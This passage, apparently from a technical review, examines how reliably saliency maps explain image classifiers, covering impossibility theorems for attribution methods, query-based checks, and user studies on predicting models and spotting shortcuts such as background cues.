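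The first control was a map made without a classifier. It subtracted a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one to mark small spots that stand out. This map was also worse in dense breasts, by 0.44 bits, so the images account for part of the gap. All three methods had larger unadjusted gaps, but after correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's excess over the control was clearly significant.

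Jaheen also replaced the learned weights with random ones. The density gap disappeared for Grad-CAM. It also disappeared for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, the only network on which the study ran that check. The gap therefore depends on what the classifiers learned.

The last control comes closest to testing whether the classifier used the lesion, which an outline can't show. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the malignancy score with the drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed the cancer may have correctly shown that the classifier was relying on other regions. A ROAD-style removal test fits this reading. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the most salient pixels lowered the score more than removing the least salient ones.

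The study used one collection of digitised films, and every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had found. Its results don't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

### Which results recur

Some findings hold across different tests. Maps usually carry some information about the classifier. They beat random rankings in the mammography audit, in the breast MRI study once the patches were properly removed, and in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments with the gentler fills. They also fall well short of isolating a planted feature, whether a watermark or an emoji. Guided backpropagation, which failed the original randomisation test, failed it again on all eight of Gevaert and colleagues' datasets.

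Grad-CAM's good results depend more on the test. It ranked first with two of the three fills that Hsieh and colleagues used, and first or nearly first with all four that Poolpol and colleagues used. But these tests remove whole regions or fill holes smoothly, which suits a coarse map like Grad-CAM's. Gevaert and colleagues also found, on most of their larger images, that coarse maps did better on some tests and fine-grained maps on others. They suggest that the two kinds of map may need different tests.

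The ranking of closely matched methods is the least stable result. It can change with the fill, the removal order, the dataset or the photograph. A difference of a few hundredths on deletion is weak evidence that one method is "more faithful" than another unless it also holds with a different fill and with the removal order reversed, and few comparisons report both.

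## Does a map tell a user how the model will respond to a changed image?

People usually read a saliency map to predict counterfactual model behaviour, meaning what the model would output if someone changed a given feature of the input. If the map of an X-ray is bright over a watermark, a developer may conclude that erasing the watermark would change the diagnosis. If a pixel has a positive score, a user may expect the output to rise when the pixel gets brighter.

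Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular attribution methods can't guarantee correct predictions of how a model will respond to a changed image. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem does not imply that every saliency map is random.

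### A hypothesis test with only the map as evidence

Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes as one feature moves by up to δ in either direction, with all other features fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the attribution but not the model, and decides by some rule, such as "reject the null hypothesis if the score is negative". The rule may be random, so in general it assigns each attribution a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

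Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis, over all models for which it is true.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, over all models for which the alternative is true.

A user who ignores the map and rejects the null hypothesis with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. For any user who ignores the map, the two add up to 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. They prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear, then under two assumptions

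specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every possible rule. Completeness here is relative to the average output over the baseline, and linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

### The same score with opposite slopes

A model with one feature is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare these two functions:

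- f(x) = x
- h(x) = 4x up to x = 1, and 6 − 2x after that

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 2 for both functions. But the slope at the input is +1 for f and −2 for h, so raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises f to 2.1 and lowers h to 1.8.

A rule that uses only the score must reject "the output rises" with the same probability q for f and h, since both have a score of 2. Its specificity is at most 1 − q because of f, and its sensitivity is at most q because of h, so their sum is at most 1. Adding thousands of pixels that both models ignore doesn't change this limit, because those pixels get scores of zero and the two maps remain identical.

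Two models can also respond identically to small changes in the input but have scores with opposite signs. Let k(x) = 6 − 5x up to x = 1, and k(x) = x after that. k and f respond identically to every change to the input smaller than 1, but the score of k is 2 − 6 = −4. A user who relied on the sign would wrongly expect the two models to respond to these changes in opposite ways.

The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They keep the chosen behaviour within δ of the input, attach a straight line beyond that distance, and adjust the line's slope until the average output over the baseline gives the required score. They also extend the result to groups of features.

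This construction shows why the two assumptions are needed. Part of the baseline has to lie more than δ from the input to leave room for the line. A black baseline satisfies this for any pixel that is clearly brighter than black. The class of possible models also has to be rich enough to contain the constructed functions. Modest ReLU networks are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and for a linear model the attribution does reveal the slope.

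### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a score alone can't rule out a model that behaves in the opposite way. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so the theorem doesn't imply that Integrated Gradients predicts the wrong direction half the time on trained classifiers. A better guarantee requires other information about the model.

The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, but some other methods also fail to distinguish f from h. Occlusion with a fill of zero lowers both functions by 2, so it gives them the same score, though the gradient can distinguish them.

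Setting x back to 0 lowers both functions by exactly 2, which matches the score. Completeness guarantees this match for a feature that acts alone, whereas the theorem concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. The cancer trial is therefore a less clear-cut example than it seems, because a trial either applies a rule or drops it, while the theorem is about features that vary continuously. The inference is still unsafe when rules interact, since a Shapley value averages a rule's effect over many combinations of rules and can be zero when positive and negative effects cancel.

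Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, which may extend far from the image. Here, the map can fail close to the image, where users most expect it to be accurate.

### Why the gradient does better for small changes

By the definition of a derivative, the gradient predicts the effect of a small enough change to any desired accuracy. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to a task in which the user must decide whether the model's output changes by at most δε/2 or by more than δε within distance δ of the image, where ε sets how much change counts. They show that when δ is small enough, the user can always answer correctly from the gradient (a specificity and sensitivity of 1), while a complete and linear method may do no better than guessing.

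The guarantee is stated for one δ that works for a whole class of models, but the proof chooses δ after the function, so it only shows that each model has its own δ. For any fixed δ, a constant function and one that is flat at the image but starts to rise steeply at a distance of δ/2 both have a gradient of zero at the image, so the gradient can't be used to distinguish them. The gradient can be trusted at a given distance only if something limits how fast the slopes change.

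*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* formalizes this condition for a user who knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction for one input. That prediction rules out part of the class. The explanation is informative if it also restricts how the remaining functions can behave on a random sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, because even a restriction in a tiny region counts.

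Gradients are uninformative for the class of all continuously differentiable functions whose slopes stay below some limit. Given any finite sample of inputs, someone could reshape the function in a tiny region around the explained input, giving it any permitted gradient there without changing its outputs on the sample. Gradients become informative if the rate at which the slopes change is also limited. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees that can be arbitrarily deep, but becomes informative if their depth is limited. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

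These proofs apply to tabular data and cover only what a user can conclude with certainty. A user who thinks a trained network is unlikely to have a sharp kink exactly at this input could still learn from its gradient. But the slopes of image classifiers can change quickly in practice. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the linear prediction typically failed within a fraction of a gray level. A gradient map would be more useful if developers also reported the measured distance over which its linear prediction holds.

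### How often is the sign wrong?

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed an average case. They took the functions f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and baselines for which the average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. They report that the score and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 25% and 50%.

With n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the average output over the baseline is 0.64a. The score is therefore (a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2.78. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. When a is between 0.5 and 2.78, the score is negative although raising x would raise the output. This has a probability of 31%.

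The calculation behind the general result assumes that x averages zero over the baseline, a condition missing from the result's statement. If the baseline is instead always 0.8, the average of x² is still 0.64, but the score becomes 0.36a − 0.2. This is positive when a is above 0.56, so the signs disagree only 2% of the time. The figure of at least a quarter therefore holds for baselines centred on zero but not for every baseline, even for these simple functions.

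### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested real networks. They used small ReLU networks for five tabular datasets, which covered wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age. For three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used standard convolutional networks, which had accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80% respectively. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained the predictions for 20 test examples.

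To find the true answers, the researchers changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 such copies. They asked two questions:

- Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? The test answers yes if the score is above some threshold.
- Is the output unusually sensitive to this feature, varying more than in 80% of comparable cases? The test answers yes if the size of the score, ignoring its sign, is above some threshold.

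The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each question and plotted the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum, though both were often near chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all the methods were close to chance. The results were similar when they varied the size of the change between 1% and 50% of the range.

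The results for tabular data are more convincing. SHAP and Integrated Gradients failed even though local methods sometimes did well on the same questions, which shows that the questions weren't impossible.

The image results are harder to interpret. The researchers sampled ten pixels per image and changed one at a time, but a single pixel often has almost no effect on a classifier. When they tried even smaller changes, the computed output sometimes did not change, so some of the "true" answers may depend on very small differences. They also computed SHAP for images by hiding groups of pixels, so a pixel's score partly reflects its neighbours. Few users want to know what happens if one pixel gets 10% brighter, rather than what would happen if a watermark were gone. The experiment is good evidence that a pixel's score is a poor guide to the effect of slightly changing that pixel, but it provides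 little evidence about the effect of removing a bright region. In removal tests, maps usually beat random rankings.

### Asking the model directly

A developer can find out exactly how the classifier responds to a particular edit, without a map, by making the edit and running the classifier once. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method to confirm that their horse classifier relied on a source tag.

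A question about a whole range of edits takes more calls. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure for finding out whether a model responds to certain features at all:

1. Choose how far the features may move, δ, and the smallest change in output that matters, ε.
2. Draw n random settings of the features within that range and run the model on each.
3. Conclude that the model uses the features if any of these runs changes the output.

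If the model ignores the features, the output never changes, so there are no false alarms and the specificity is 1. The sensitivity depends on how abruptly the model can react. Suppose its output changes by at most L times the change in a feature. If the output differs by ε at some setting, it must also differ at every setting within ε/L of that one, so the response can't hide in an arbitrarily narrow gap. For one feature, the paper gives

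sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each random setting has a 40% chance of landing where the output differs, so five calls give a sensitivity of 92%.

With more features, the random setting has to be close enough in all of them at once. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance of this per call falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 calls, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 calls and reaches 90% at about 22,000.

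The formula also assumes that the output differs on both sides of the strongest response. This is too optimistic when that response lies at the edge of the range, where it has only one side. In the worst case, all ten features are at their limits, so the chance per call is 0.2¹⁰ and reaching a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22 million calls.

The number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features, and the paper proves that no other way of choosing the queries avoids this in the worst case. An ordinary photograph has far too many pixels for such a guarantee, and the limit L is rarely known.

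A classifier that has learned to use a watermark is unlikely to respond only to one rare combination of the watermark's pixel values. Replacing the whole watermark with plausible background takes one call to the model and will usually reveal the reliance, although the result depends on the background chosen. Saliency maps can still save work by suggesting which regions to edit. The developer then draws the conclusion from the edited images, so a misleading map only wastes some calls.

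### Advice that can't be both useful and stable

A user may also want to know how to change an input to get a different decision. Researchers call this recourse, and the standard example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to improve. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that, in general, no single attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores.

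A one-feature example shows why a score can't always be both helpful and robust. Suppose a model outputs yes when x² is at least 1, and the user can change x by at most 1. At x = −0.5, only lowering x leads to a yes, so a helpful score is negative. At x = 0.5, only raising x does, so a helpful score is positive. A robust score can't jump from negative to positive, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it doesn't indicate a direction, although the user could still get a yes by moving in at least one.

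Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. A method could avoid the problem by returning several attributions for one input. At x = 0, it could return one for raising x and another for lowering x, since either change would work. Fokkema and colleagues also identify classes of continuous functions for which recourse is possible.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this failure occurs where the best direction switches, whereas their theorem applies at any input. The recourse result is also a reason to be wary of tests that reward a method for stable maps, since the right advice can differ between two similar images.

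### Can people learn to predict a classifier from its maps?

The theorems assume that the user has only the scores. Real users also see the photograph and many other examples, and they know something about foxes and leaves. Experiments are needed to determine whether maps help them.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a map could help only if people learned a rule from it that carried over to new images. One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps that marked visually striking areas without using the classifier, to test whether any heatmap would help by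 making people pay more attention.

In the first of three tasks, an Inception network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and two classes it often confused, kit fox and red fox. The table gives people's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, averaged over the rounds, so 1.10 means 10% more correct predictions.

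| Map seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The maps helped people predict the model's outputs for the huskies and wolves. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were all significantly better than no map. This result agrees with the earlier test of LIME on a similar classifier, but it is stronger evidence because the study measured what people could predict rather than whether they trusted the model.

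The benefit was smaller for leaves, where the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map. No method helped for foxes. The type of map people saw explained about 9% of the variation in their scores for huskies and wolves and about 4% for leaves.

It makes sense that the best method depended on the task. A coarse Grad-CAM map is good enough to highlight a snowy background, but fine maps are probably better for showing the veins or edges of a leaf. Colin and colleagues were surprised that the gradient did well on leaves, since it had been among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves.

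They tested three explanations for the failure with foxes, and the one that fitted best was that the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. If the maps for both foxes are bright over the ears, they show that the ears matter but not which ear shape makes the network predict "red fox". This is close to the gap in the theorem, where a score can mark a feature as important without showing how the output would respond if that feature changed. The other two explanations were that the fox maps were less faithful or more complicated. The maps were no less faithful according to the deletion test, and across the tasks, methods with better deletion scores were if anything slightly less useful. The fox maps were also no more complicated.

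The evidence for this explanation comes from only three tasks, and the fox task used a single pair of classes, chosen because the network often misclassified them. People without maps predicted only about 60% of the network's outputs on that task, so there may have been no simple rule for a map to show.

### A comparison from 2025

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in a study of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw one kind of map, made for a ResNet-50 on 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they studied three photographs with maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

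| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures of prediction, and better than guided backpropagation at estimating accuracy. The differences are small and may come partly from how the maps looked. The Grad-CAM maps lay over the clearly visible photograph, while the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. Trust and satisfaction were about the same in all three groups, so people didn't notice that some maps helped them less.

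All three groups saw maps, so the study can't show whether any map was better than none. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates as only slightly better than chance, but they may be worse than that. A pretrained ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

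Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical measures in the study, including deletion. Kares and colleagues therefore suggest that it may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Guided backpropagation would be a poor choice for audits, because its maps barely depend on the layers that turn visual patterns into a decision. Most of the measures also did not track how well people made predictions. For example, people who saw Grad-CAM or LIME maps made better predictions for classes whose maps changed more when the image changed slightly.

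Kares and colleagues describe two other studies that found benefits. In one, Grad-CAM allowed people to make better-than-chance predictions, and in the other, it helped more than LIME in a game. The positive results are mostly for Grad-CAM and are modest outside tasks where the classifier uses a large, obvious cue.

### Can people find a faulty model?

Developers often use maps for debugging, to notice when something is wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network classified the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

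Most of the maps revealed the model's reliance on the background. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that covers only the background. On a measure of structural similarity where random maps score about zero, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser standard, but high scores were easier to reach there because the standard was partly based on each method's own map of the empty background.

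Maps were much less useful for finding training images with wrong labels. For every method, the map of an image looked very similar whether the network had learned the correct label for it or the wrong one.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

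| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People also rejected a model whose top layer had been reset and one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. They judged those two models, and the one trained with wrong labels, mainly by the predicted breeds, which were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps.

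This is a little too pessimistic about the background shortcut. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating fell from 4 to 2, and most participants said the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. The maps seem to have made them suspicious, though some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both the normal and the faulty model. For the other faults, participants could reasonably go by the labels, because anyone who recognises the breed can see the mistake without a map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently on a task they know less about, such as reading scans.

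The participants only had to decide whether to sell the model, not name its fault. Naming a fault is harder when nobody suspects it beforehand. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations have often worked for misleading cues that researchers already suspected, but seem less effective for unexpected ones. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's watermark can compare maps for images with and without it, or erase the watermark and check whether the prediction changes. Someone without a suspicion has to notice an odd pattern among many heatmaps and guess what it means.

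Saliency maps can sometimes help users find cues they didn't expect. LIME's maps led most of the students in the husky experiment to notice the snow, and heatmaps also revealed the source tag in the horse photographs. Both cues were easy to recognise and occupied a definite place in the image. When a classifier relies on a slight tint across the whole photograph, the user has no specific place to look.
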